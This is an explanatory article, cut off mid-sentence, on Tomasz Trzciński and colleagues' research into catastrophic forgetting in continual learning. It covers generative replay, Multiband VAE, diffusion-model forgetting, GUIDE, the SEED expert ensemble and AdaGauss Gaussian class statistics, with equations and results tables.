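# Tomasz Trzciński's research on continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

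## Catastrophic forgetting and the aims of Trzciński's research

Tomasz Trzciński is a professor of computer vision at Warsaw University of Technology. Since about 2020, he and his collaborators, many of them doctoral students, have studied continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks or a changing stream of data instead of on everything at once. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. The group's papers, which mostly use images, propose ways to reduce that loss or examine where in a network it occurs.

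In *Deep generative view on continual learning*, the outline of a course he taught in April 2022, Trzciński gave the example of a network that detects virus infections. When it is retrained on data about a newly discovered strain, its precision on all the older strains drops. The obvious remedy is to retrain it from scratch on the old and new data together, but he objected that there is often too much data for this, and that another strain can be discovered before retraining finishes.

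### Why new training destroys old abilities

A network's abilities reside in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes them in small steps. At each step a program computes the loss, a measure of the network's error on a batch of examples, and then the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The program moves the weights $θ$ a short way in the opposite direction:

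$$θ \leftarrow θ - η\,∇L_{new}(θ)$$

Here $η$ sets the size of the step, and the rule does not include the old task's loss. Suppose training on the old task left the weights at $θ^*$, close to a minimum of the old loss, and training on new data has since shifted them by a small amount $d$. The old loss has then risen by roughly $\frac{1}{2}d^T H d$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the old loss at $θ^*$. Shifting a weight that hardly affects the old loss barely raises it, while shifting a sensitive one raises it a great deal, but the update rule does not account for this difference.

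Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks lost most of what they had learned after even a little training on different data. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable circumstances. The results contradicted a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that thousands of small changes would mostly cancel out, which van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). The network is large enough to hold both tasks, since it learns both when the trainer mixes old and new examples.

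Forgetting is easy to prevent by freezing a network's weights, but the network then learns nothing new. Most methods trade some stability (keeping old knowledge) for plasticity (acquiring new knowledge), or the reverse. An average score can hide this trade-off. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a network with 0% accuracy on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same mean as a network with those figures reversed.

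### Learning settings and measures of accuracy

How hard the problem is depends a good deal on what information the model receives at test time. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network trains first on pictures of pianos and guitars, then on saxophones and violins. In task-incremental learning, each test picture comes with a label identifying its task, so the network only has to separate pianos from guitars or saxophones from violins. An engineer could avoid forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for each task. The interesting question in this setting is whether sharing one network gives better performance for the resources it uses.

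In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model must tell all of them apart without being told which task a picture comes from. For example, it may have to distinguish guitars from violins without ever having trained on the two together. The model must in effect identify both the task, which is usually harder, and the class within it, so the two accuracies multiply. If it identifies the task for 80% of pictures and then picks the right class for 95% of those, its overall accuracy is 76%.

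Another setting is domain-incremental learning, in which the classes stay fixed but the inputs change, as when a driving system is used in new weather. It matters below because descriptions of "changing data" often fit this setting better than class-incremental learning.

Most papers in the field report last accuracy, average incremental accuracy, or both. Last accuracy is the accuracy over all classes seen, measured after the final task. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the accuracies measured after each task. If a model scores 90% after its first task, 70% after its second and 56% after its third, its last accuracy is 56% and its average incremental accuracy is (90 + 70 + 56) / 3 = 72%. Two papers may therefore report different figures for the same model. The average is nearly always higher because it includes the early measurements, when there were fewer classes to confuse.

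Some of the fall from 90 to 56 occurs because thirty classes are harder to tell apart than ten, even for a model that forgets nothing. Researchers therefore also report the score from joint training, in which a model trains on the data of all tasks at once, as the practical upper reference. The gap between a continual method's score and the joint training score is more informative about the method than either score alone.

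### The main remedies

The remedies fall into a few families, which many methods combine.

- Limits on weight change add a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks, often of the form $\frac{1}{2}(θ-θ^*)^T Σ(θ-θ^*)$, where $Σ$ estimates each weight's importance.
- Knowledge distillation trains the new model to reproduce the outputs or features of an older one, called the teacher.
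- Stored examples, or exemplars, are real training examples from earlier tasks that the trainer keeps and mixes in with the new data.
- Generative replay puts samples from a generative model in the place of stored data.
- Separate network parts give each task some weights of its own, which later training leaves alone.

Distillation recurs throughout the group's work. Before a new task begins, the trainer saves a frozen copy of the network as the teacher. During the new task, every image goes through both networks, and the loss gains a term that grows as the new network's answers depart from the teacher's. This term compares the probabilities that the two networks assign to all the old classes, softened so that the small ones count too. If the teacher labels a picture of a violin "guitar, 70%; piano, 30%", the picture carries some information about guitars, even though no pictures of guitars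 are left. The best-known version, learning without forgetting, has only the new task's images for this comparison. According to van de Ven and colleagues, it tends to work when old and new inputs have a similar structure, but there is no guarantee otherwise. Other versions compare features, which are the numbers that the network computes before it classifies an image.

In the public summary of his first large grant on continual learning, the National Science Centre's *Deep Generative View on Continual Learning*, Trzciński wrote that penalties on weight change slow forgetting without really preventing it, that networks which expand with every task do not suit long-lived systems, and that stored examples can take up a tremendous amount of space. He proposed generative models instead. His objections to the other methods are fair, but generative replay has a difficulty too, because a good generative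 model is itself hard to train one task at a time, as van de Ven and colleagues point out.

### People, grants and institutions

Trzciński received his doctorate in 2014 from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and has taught in Warsaw since 2015. His staff page, Warsaw University of Technology's *Tomasz Trzciński*, also lists an associate professorship at Jagiellonian University in Kraków from 2020 to 2023. In June 2022, the research institute IDEAS NCBR (2022) announced that he would head its computer vision group, soon named "Zero-waste machine learning in computer vision". IDEAS NCBR (2024) reported in August 2024 that he had received the title of full professor while leading that group. He also directs the Warsaw unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. By December 2026, he was director of the research and development centre at IDEAS Research Institute, which reports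 to Poland's ministers of digital affairs and national defence, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Prof. Trzciński* (2026).

Two grants from the National Science Centre, Poland's funder of basic research, set the direction of this work. "Deep generative view on continual learning" ran from 2021 to 2024. "Continual self-supervised representation learning", dated 2022 to 2026, concerns networks that learn from images without human labels. The titles describe the funded work only loosely. For example, Rypeść, Cygert and colleagues acknowledge the generative grant in *Divide and not forget* (2024), a paper on class-incremental learning with an ensemble of expert networks.

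The same co-authors recur in Trzciński's entry in the dblp computer science bibliography (*Tomasz Trzcinski*). Kamil Deja and Wojciech Masarczyk appear often in the earlier work on generative models, and Grzegorz Rypeść, Daniel Marczak, Filip Szatkowski and Sebastian Cygert in the later work on classification. Szatkowski is Trzciński's doctoral student, and Rypeść was a doctoral candidate at IDEAS NCBR and the university. Trzciński's most important collaborator is probably Bartłomiej Twardowski, whom IDEAS NCBR (2024) described as one of its research team leaders and a researcher at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona.

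Author order helps indicate how much of this research should be credited to Trzciński. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who directed it. Trzciński is listed last on several papers from 2022 and 2023. Of the five continual-learning papers he co-wrote for the conferences ICLR, ECCV and NeurIPS in 2024, Twardowski is listed last on four and Cygert on one. The convention is loose, but the author order suggests a shared programme more than one professor's project.

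Joost van de Weijer, a continual-learning researcher at the same Barcelona centre, has written at least two papers with Trzciński. Szatkowski, Yang and colleagues' *Auxiliary Classifiers Improve Stability and Efficiency in Continual Learning* (2024) grew out of work on early-exit networks, models that can answer before their last layer. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues' *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) is about attackers who tamper with training data. Van de Weijer also works with members of the group without Trzciński, as in a 2025 paper on model merging (combining the weights of several trained models) by Marczak, Cygert, Twardowski, van de Weijer and others, listed on Gdańsk University of Technology's *Sebastian Cygert* page.

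### Stated aims and claimed benefits

The grant summaries and the group's web page contain larger promises than the papers do. This is normal, since a grant summary describes what the applicant hopes to find, but these texts are evidence only of the researchers' motives.

Trzciński's most ambitious hope is to give neural networks a memory like a person's. He opened the National Science Centre summary of the generative grant with Henry Molaison, a patient who had part of his brain removed in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept distant memories but could no longer form new ones. Trzciński wrote that the most advanced AI systems suffer from "the very same symptoms", and he promised networks that would consolidate knowledge "in the same way humans do".

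The comparison is vivid but somewhat misleading. Molaison kept his old memories but could not form new ones, whereas a network with catastrophic forgetting learns new tasks readily and loses what it learned before. He is more like a network that is trained once and then frozen, an approach also criticised in the same summary. In his 2022 course outline, Trzciński presented human-like consolidation as a hypothesis that generative models take in knowledge without labels much as biological systems do. Higher accuracy on an image benchmark would not confirm this, since a method can work well for reasons unrelated to brains.

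The self-supervised grant rests on a narrower conjecture. In the National Science Centre's summary of the project, Trzciński reasoned that self-supervised systems learn more like people do, and so might also forget differently, and less. An experiment can settle at least the claim about forgetting, by training networks with and without labels on the same sequence of tasks and comparing what they forget.

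Saving computation is the aim closest to the zero-waste idea. The group's page at IDEAS NCBR lists three things a model could reuse instead of discarding: computations from earlier processing steps, partial information available when the model runs (knowing that a photograph comes from a beach narrows down what is in it), and knowledge from earlier training. Continual learning allows the model to reuse knowledge from earlier training. *Zero-waste machine learning* (Trzciński, Twardowski and colleagues, 2024) presents the same programme as research questions, including how a model can build on already trained models and so need fewer new examples.

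Continual learning could reduce the computation used for retraining. Van de Ven and colleagues note that companies often retrain whole networks from scratch when new data arrive, because updating on the new data alone does not work. But continual methods are not necessarily efficient. Replay requires training repeatedly on old material, and separate network parts take up more memory with every task. The page presents the gain in efficiency as a hypothesis. Testing it requires measuring computation or energy alongside accuracy, for both training and use.

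Privacy is a common argument for exemplar-free methods, which keep no real examples from earlier tasks. A hospital, for instance, may have to delete patients' scans after training. This argument appears in the National Science Centre's summary of a related project on ensembles, whose intended users are in healthcare and finance. It does not appear in Trzciński's two grant summaries, and in the one on generative models the objection to storing data is the space it takes up. Even after the data is deleted, a trained model can reveal something about its training examples. Trzciński has co-written work on attacks that exploit this in models that generate images.

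Another aim is robustness, which in this research mostly means coping with changing data. Szatkowski and colleagues motivate their paper with models that "must adapt to changing data distributions", and the generative grant's example is a self-driving car. The usual experiment tests a much milder change. Szatkowski and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and trained on one after another. New classes arrive at known points, but all the photographs come from the same collection. A good result shows that a model can learn new categories, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle fog, a dirty lens or a street in another country.

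A model that copes with change can still be vulnerable to sabotage. Pawlak and colleagues found that an attacker who corrupts the images of a single task can damage performance on the tasks before and after it. Robustness to change or sabotage also differs from AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. IDEAS NCBR (2024) reported that Trzciński named three main threats from AI at a conference in January 2024: inflated expectations, the loss of the habit of thinking, and taking predictions of mass job losses too seriously.

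## Generative and self-supervised models as protection against forgetting

Several of the group's papers test or rely on the idea that networks trained without labels forget less than networks trained to classify. A network trained only to tell pianos from guitars can discard everything else about a picture, including details it will need when it later learns to recognise saxophones. Training it to reproduce the whole picture, or to recognise the picture after changes to its colours and framing, forces it to keep more. The network's features should then suit the next task better, and training on that task should change them less.

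### Autoencoders compared with classifiers

In *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021) compared three networks that differed only in their output layer and training objective. One was an ordinary classifier, and another was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The third was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which also keeps its codes close to a normal distribution, so that decoding a random code produces a new image. Each network learned five two-class tasks from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with no protection against forgetting.

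Because the outputs differ, the researchers compared the networks' features from the layer just before the output. During each task they trained a linear classifier on these features and then froze it. If its accuracy fell later, the features must have changed. Accuracy on the ordinary classifier's features dropped as soon as the next task began and fell towards chance level. Average accuracy on the features of the autoencoder and the VAE stayed above 90% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder forgot considerably, though more steadily than the classifier, and the VAE forgot least.

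In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained each network on the first task only, then fitted a linear classifier to its features for all ten classes. When the networks had been trained on just two digits, the autoencoder's features gave 82.9% accuracy on all ten, compared with 58.6% for the VAE's and 31.4% for the classifier's. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 44.4%, 37.4% and 23.3%. The researchers concluded that poor transfer to later tasks is the main reason classifiers forget.

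That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The layer before an autoencoder's output is one step away from the pixels, so it holds something close to the picture itself. A linear classifier on MNIST's raw pixels gets about 90% on all ten digits, and raw pixels don't change as a network learns new tasks. 82.9% is respectable given that the autoencoder had to pass each digit through a layer of only eight numbers, but the experiment has no pixel baseline for comparison. MNIST is also very easy. The researchers themselves asked whether anyone should still use it as a benchmark, since a network with no defence against forgetting can score over 90%. CIFAR-10 is the better test, and the autoencoder did forget on it.

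### Generative replay and its errors

Generative replay, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts a generative model to more direct use. It works as follows.

1. Train a generator and a classifier on the first task.
2. When a new task arrives, generate images of the old classes and mix them with the new real images.
3. Train the classifier on the mixture.
4. Train the generator on such a mixture too, so that it can produce all the classes next time, and return to step 2.

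Errors build up in step 4 because each generator after the first learns the first task's classes from the previous generator's samples. After five tasks, this has happened four times.

In *GUIDE*, Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024) measured the damage from one such round. They trained a diffusion model, a type of generator explained below, on half of CIFAR-10's classes and then on the other half with replay. Its samples covered 55% of the variety in the real images of the first half before the second stage of training, and 37% after it. A model retrained on all the real data still covered 52%. The share of samples that looked realistic did not fall, so a replay generator can lose variety within a class while its pictures still look good. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, unusual pictures disappeared first. The model still generated apples on plain backgrounds, but it lost the ones in cluttered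 scenes.

Training on generated samples can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when the generator has forgotten nothing. In *Joint Diffusion Models in Continual Learning*, which Trzciński did not co-author, Skierś and Deja (2024) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and then continued its training on samples from a diffusion model trained on the same data. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply, although no new task had been introduced.

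### Multiband VAE

In *Multiband VAE*, Deja, Wawrzyński and colleagues (2021) tried to make replay less destructive. They assumed that generative models forget "in the same way as other neural structures", which seems to contradict the autoencoder study, whose three authors all co-wrote this paper. The two claims are compatible because they concern different abilities. A VAE's features may still describe old images accurately after its decoder has stopped producing such images from random codes.

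Their method splits the training for each task into two stages. In the local stage, a VAE trains on the new task's images alone, so replayed images cannot interfere. It maximises

$$E[\log p(x|λ)] - D_{KL}(q(λ|x)\,\|\,N(0,I))$$

where $λ$ is the code of image $x$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. After the first task, this VAE's decoder becomes the global decoder, the main model that must eventually draw everything. After later tasks the program discards the local decoder and uses only the codes.

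In the global stage, a small network called the translator takes a code and its task number $i$ and maps them to a point in a latent space that all tasks share. The global decoder turns that point into an image. Writing $t$ for the translator and $p$ for the decoder, training minimises

$$\sum_i \|x^i - p(t(λ^i, i))\|^2$$

over all tasks so far. For the new task, the training pairs are real images and their local codes. For old tasks, they are random codes and the images that a frozen copy of the translator and decoder produces from them. At first only the translator trains, which lets it find a suitable place for the new codes without disturbing the decoder, and then both train together. It would be simpler to reserve a separate region of the latent space for each task, but tasks could then share little of what they have in common. *Adapt &amp; Align* (2023), a later paper by Deja, Cywiński,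 Rybarczyk and Trzciński, keeps the translator for the same reason.

The method also allows some overwriting, which the paper calls controlled forgetting. If the cosine similarity between a replayed image and a real new image in the shared space exceeds a threshold (0.95 in the main experiments), the real image replaces the replayed one as the training target. For example, a new picture of a boot can replace a degraded copy of an old one. This only helps when old kinds of data come back. For sequences in which every class is new, the paper sets the threshold to 1, which in practice turns the mechanism off.

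They judged the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. On MNIST split into five tasks, Multiband VAE scored 24, plain generative replay 120 and the best rival 48. In a harder test, which spread the classes unevenly over ten tasks so that some classes returned, the scores were 41, 254 and 120. But on the same test with Fashion-MNIST, Multiband VAE roughly tied with CURL, a method that adds parts to its network as it learns (82 against 83). CURL was slightly ahead on twenty tasks of handwritten characters until they gave Multiband VAE convolutional layers.

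The most realistic test used simulated detector responses from ALICE, an experiment at CERN, split into five tasks by the energy of the incoming particle. The data change gradually, as they might when a collider's settings change. Multiband VAE matched the true distribution better than plain replay (a distance of 6.6 versus 11.1), and its output for some earlier energies improved after training on later ones.

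The paper also tests the components by adding them one at a time on ten-task MNIST. Two-stage training alone cut the FID from 254 to 64. The translator lowered it to 53, an extra set of binary codes to 44, and controlled forgetting to 41. Learning the new task separately therefore helped far more than the latent space alignment in the paper's title. Using a VAE also limited the results. On photographs of faces split evenly over ten tasks, the method nearly equalled a VAE trained on all the data at once (89 against 88), but both scores are poor. The paper leaves out CIFAR because VAEs model such varied pictures badly.

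### Forgetting in diffusion models

Diffusion models make much better images. During training, a program adds random noise $ε$ to an image, with more noise at later steps $t$, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$ by minimising $\|ε - ε_θ(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

*Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models* (Zając, Deja and colleagues, including Trzciński, 2023) tests diffusion models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each split into five tasks of two classes. The models received the task number but no class labels. Without protection against forgetting, the average FID on MNIST was 62, and by the end the model generated only the latest classes, whichever task was requested. Generative replay reduced the FID to 10.4. Storing 200 real images per task reduced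 it further, to 6.4, when the old images had a hundredth of the weight of the new ones in the loss. With equal weights, the model overfitted to the stored images and the FID was 15.6.

This result weakens Trzciński's objection that stored examples take up too much space. Two hundred MNIST images occupy about 160 kilobytes, far less than the weights of a diffusion model. Privacy would be a better reason to avoid storing examples.

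Forgetting also varied with the amount of noise. In the unprotected model, the error on old images hardly rose for lightly noised pictures (step 50 of 1,000) but rose much more for heavily noised ones (step 700). The model could still clean up a nearly finished picture of an old class, but it could no longer create one from noise. Bits per dimension, a standard likelihood measure, barely changed because it gives most weight to the light-noise steps, which is why Zając and colleagues warn against relying on it. Their finding may also explain the autoencoder study's results, since reconstructing a picture from its own code is more like cleaning up a lightly noised picture than creating a new one.

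Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, found that standard generative replay caused a catastrophic loss of denoising ability. To prevent this, they trained the new model to copy the old model's whole denoising process as well as its finished images. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) combines this distillation with a penalty on weight changes.

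### Replaying the examples most at risk

GUIDE changes which images the generator replays, but does not address the generator's own forgetting. Ordinary replay samples random images of old classes from the old diffusion model, and the classifier would recognise most of them anyway. Cywiński and colleagues instead steer the model towards images that the classifier is about to confuse with a new class.

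Suppose the old classes include fish and the new ones include snowmobiles. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture $\hat{z}_0$ and shows it to the classifier $f$ that is currently in training. It picks the new class that the classifier finds most likely, $y_{new}$, and adjusts the predicted noise:

$$\hat{ε} = ε_{old}(x_t, t, y_{old}) + s\,∇_{x_t} ℓ(f(\hat{z}_0), y_{new})$$

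$ℓ$ is the classifier's loss for the new class, and $s$ sets the steering strength. Since sampling removes the predicted noise, the added gradient pushes the image towards the new class. But the old diffusion model was never trained on snowmobiles, so it still generates a fish, perhaps on a snowy background. The classifier then trains on this image with the label "fish". The program generates new samples as the classifier's boundary between classes moves.

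GUIDE's samples lie nearer the classifier's decision boundary than random ones. A small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels altered the classifier's answer for 73% of GUIDE's samples and 55% of random ones. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, accuracy after the last task rose from 28.3% with random replay to 41.7% with GUIDE. The published scores use the best steering strength for each benchmark, which an engineer would not know in advance. Even the weakest setting tested beat random replay on all five benchmarks, though the gain on five-task CIFAR-100 shrank from 13 points to about 3.

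In a further experiment, the researchers tested GUIDE and random replay with diffusion models trained on all the real data so far, so these generators had forgotten nothing. Random replay with them still did worse than GUIDE with its ordinary generator, which does forget. GUIDE with the better generators came close to a classifier trained on all the real old images, so much of the gap between ordinary GUIDE and that classifier must come from forgetting in the diffusion model.

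GUIDE requires a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, it took 83 hours on one GPU, 9% more than random replay with a diffusion model and 26% less than DDGR, an earlier diffusion method. Methods without diffusion models took between one and two and a half hours. Using 1,000 denoising steps per sample instead of 50 raised accuracy from 64.1% to 71.8% but was about 17 times slower. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fit in roughly 150 megabytes, so the method saves very little storage on this benchmark.

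Skierś and Deja later improved on GUIDE by a wide margin. They used one network for both generation and classification, with the diffusion model's internal features as the classifier's input. As in Multiband VAE, a copy of the model first learns the new task alone. The main model then trains on samples from the old model and the copy, while distillation keeps its outputs close to theirs. The table gives accuracy after the last task, in per cent. The distillation column shows results for the learning without forgetting method, which needs no generator, and the last column shows results for a classifier that keeps every real image from earlier tasks.

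| Benchmark | Distillation only | Random diffusion replay | GUIDE | Skierś and Deja | All real data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 49.6 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 37.5 | 28.3 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 27.9 | 15.9 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 33.9 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 54.5 | 50.6 |

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, plain distillation beat GUIDE and nearly matched the joint model with a small fraction of the compute. Replay helped far more on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

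When Skierś and Deja removed one component at a time on CIFAR-10, removing two-stage training hurt most (36.7%), as the Multiband VAE results would suggest. The model reached 48.2% without distillation and 68.4% with separate networks for generating and classifying. Skierś and Deja explain the benefit of a shared network by the similarity of its samples to real data, as judged by its own classifier's responses, which makes distillation on those samples work better. This explanation is narrower than the idea that generative features resist forgetting, which the result also appears to support.

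Large pre-trained diffusion models also forget. Staniszewski, Zaleska and Deja (2024) found in *Low-Rank Continual Personalization of Diffusion Models* that teaching a model new objects or styles in sequence eroded the earlier ones, and that merging the small sets of added weights reduced this forgetting. Some of Deja's current work avoids retraining. According to *Badacze sztucznej inteligencji laureatami 22. edycji Nagrody im. Witolda Lipskiego* (Nauka w Polsce, 2026), a notice of a Polish computer science award, Deja has shown that knowledge in generative models is surprisingly well organised, and the team now builds tools that change a model's behaviour directly.

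### Labels and the role of the projector

Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images without generating new ones. They are trained to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image, made for instance by cropping and recolouring it. Earlier studies had found that such networks forget less than those trained with labels. Trzciński and his co-authors doubted this finding in *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning* (Marczak, Cygert et al., 2023), because the extra information in labels should not make features worse.

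Marczak and colleagues noticed that the comparison between self-supervised and supervised training had been unequal. Self-supervised methods place a projector, a small extra network, between the feature extractor and the loss and discard it after training, while ordinary supervised training has no projector. They added one to supervised training and trained all the networks on the same sequences of tasks, without any method against forgetting. They then classified test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, with the following accuracies in per cent.

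| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, no projector | 59.8 | 45.3 | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| Labels and projector | 65.9 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| No labels (SimCLR) | 72.4 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 54.7 |
| No labels (Barlow Twins) | 76.2 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 57.0 |

With a projector, supervised training overtook both self-supervised methods on three of the four benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, it stayed ahead even with only about 30% of the training data, or with 40% of the labels wrong. Self-supervised learning still did better on CIFAR-10, possibly because each task has only two classes, so a label carries very little information.

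These scores measure feature quality, not the performance of a working continual classifier. The nearest-neighbour test uses real images from every task, which an exemplar-free system would no longer have. It is therefore a more lenient test than the frozen classifiers in the autoencoder study, because features can change a lot and still score well if they keep the classes separate.

The projector seems to work by keeping features varied. Without it, supervised features collapsed onto roughly as many independent directions as there were training classes, leaving little for later tasks to use. Features trained with a projector became more varied with each task. Beyond having a single hidden layer, the projector's design hardly mattered. The most useful part of that layer was batch normalisation, which rescales each feature over a batch of images.

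A two-task experiment is stronger evidence against the original idea. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, and tested them on CIFAR-10 again. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points with labels alone, by 9.7 without labels, and by 4.5 with labels and a projector. The self-supervised network ended at 79.1%, slightly below the 80.8% for one trained only on CIFAR-100, so it had kept nothing useful that was specific to CIFAR-10. Its forgetting looked mild partly because it had learned less to begin with (88.8% against 93.7%), and partly because features from CIFAR-100 suit CIFAR-10 quite well.

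Trzciński's self-supervised grant was based on the conjecture that networks trained without labels forget less. This holds in comparison with plain supervised training, but mostly fails when both kinds of network have a projector. The projector matters much less when a method against forgetting is used. With PFR, a form of feature distillation, supervised training on CIFAR-100 in five tasks scored 63.3% without a projector on the classifier and 63.6% with one. The best self-supervised combination reached 58.6%. Self-supervised learning still has a practical advantage because it can use any amount of unlabelled data.

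Recent work from outside the group also suggests that how a network's features are organised matters more than whether it is trained with labels. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) compared pairs of small networks that draw the same image, all trained without class labels. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by selection, and the other learned to copy the picture by gradient descent. Repeatedly retraining both networks on part of the image damaged the rest much less in the Picbreeder networks, where a single weight may open a whole mouth. The advantage held only for changes that suited the network's existing organisation, and too large a change could still destroy it. Training new networks to copy the well-organised features also reduced forgetting.

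## Learning new classes without keeping old examples

Generative replay needs a generator that can produce images of every old class. Several of the group's later methods instead store a much smaller statistical description of each class's features. A classifier can use these descriptions to recognise old classes without any real or generated images, but the descriptions go out of date as the network learns.

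### A class as a Gaussian

After training on a task, the program passes every image of a class through the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of $S$ numbers, called features. It stores the mean of these lists, $μ$, and their covariance matrix, $Σ$. The diagonal of $Σ$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The mean and covariance define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over the latent space where the features lie. The program can then delete the images.

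To classify a new image with features $r$, the program computes a score for each class $c$ and picks the class with the lowest:

$$d_c = (r-μ_c)^T Σ_c^{-1} (r-μ_c) + \ln|Σ_c|$$

This is Bayes' rule for equally common classes. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image lies from the class mean relative to the class's spread. The second term offsets the advantage that the first term gives to widely spread classes.

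Suppose there is only one feature. Guitars have mean 0 and variance 1, violins have mean 5 and variance 9, and a new picture has the value 2.2. The picture is closer to the guitar mean, but its score is 4.84 for guitars and about 3.07 for violins, so the classifier picks the lower score and answers "violin". A classifier that stored only the means would wrongly answer "guitar".

### SEED and its five experts

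SEED, the method in *Divide and not forget*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. It keeps five feature extractors, or experts, and trains only one on each task, so the Gaussians in the other four stay valid. The experts share some early layers, which stay fixed after the first task.

Each of the first five tasks trains a different expert. From the sixth task on, the program picks one existing expert to train on each new task. For each expert, it passes the new images through that expert, fits a Gaussian to each new class, and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between all pairs of new classes. The expert with the highest total already separates the new classes best, so it should need the least change. The program then trains that expert, using distillation to keep its features close to their old values.

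At test time, each expert turns its Gaussian scores into class probabilities. SEED softens these probabilities so that one very confident expert does not dominate the average, then averages them across experts. Without the softening, average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks fell from 61.7% to 59.2%. It fell to 54.1% when the researchers stored only the class means.

In that test, SEED scored 61.7%, the best rival, learning without forgetting, 47.0%, and joint training 71.4%. The real gap between SEED and joint training is wider than those scores suggest, because SEED's is an average incremental accuracy, the mean of its accuracies after each task. With fifty tasks, SEED scored 42.6% and the best rival 27.0%. SEED also did well on DomainNet, where successive tasks can switch between photographs, sketches and paintings. It scored 39.2% over 36 tasks, against 27.5% for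 the best rival and 69.1% for joint training.

Much of SEED's lead comes from having several networks. An ordinary ensemble, which trains all five networks on every task, scored 56.9% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, closing about two thirds of the gap between the best rival and SEED. Size does not explain the whole lead, because a smaller SEED with 460,000 stored numbers, including its Gaussians, scored 54.7%, while FeTrIL, which uses a frozen feature extractor, scored 46.3% with 473,000. Choosing experts by overlap also gave better average results than choosing them at random or in rotation.

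SEED's lead shrinks when the first task is large. With 40 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes in the first task, it beat FeTrIL by 1.4 to 4.6 points. On ImageNet-Subset, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it led by 3.3 points with six tasks but fell behind with more tasks. With 40 classes in the first of 21 tasks, FeTrIL scored 67.1% and SEED 63.0%.

### Drift, collapse and the bias towards recent tasks

SEED does not correct the old Gaussians in the expert it trains. These Gaussians no longer match the new features because of feature drift, which occurs when the features of old classes move as the extractor learns a new task.

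Two rival methods from Trzciński's collaborators, neither of which he co-wrote, handle drift differently. FeCAM, by Goswami, Liu, Twardowski and van de Weijer, freezes the extractor after the first task, which prevents drift but also stops the network from learning new features. EFC, by Magistri, Trinci, van de Weijer and others, keeps training the extractor and shifts each old class mean by an estimate of its drift, but leaves the covariance unchanged.

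Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues presented AdaGauss, which updates both the means and the covariances of old classes, in *Task-recency bias strikes back* (2024). They also found a problem with the covariances caused by dimensional collapse, where the features vary in only a few independent directions, as in the group's supervised networks without a projector. The collapse was worst in the early tasks, when the extractor had seen few classes.

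The Bayes classifier inverts the covariance matrix, which turns very small variances into very large numbers. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in a direction with variance 1, but 25 in a direction with variance 0.01. The $\ln|Σ_c|$ term offsets only 4.6 of the increase. The computed distances from images to the early classes therefore tend to be too large, and the classifier assigns too many images to recent classes. This is a form of task-recency bias. The better-known form comes from a trained output layer, which this classifier doesn't have.

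### How AdaGauss works

For each new task, AdaGauss trains the extractor with the loss

$$L = L_{CE} + L_{AC} + λL_{PKD}$$

$L_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, computed on the new classes only. It teaches the extractor to tell them apart.

$L_{PKD}$ is distillation through a projector, $φ$. If $F_t$ is the current extractor and $F_{t-1}$ the frozen previous one, it adds up

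$$\|φ(F_t(x)) - F_{t-1}(x)\|^2$$

over the images $x$ in a batch. Plain feature distillation would require the new features to equal the old ones. Here they can change as long as $φ$ can still recover the old ones from them. The weight $λ$, set to 10, determines how strongly this term counts against learning the new classes.

$L_{AC}$ is the anti-collapse loss:

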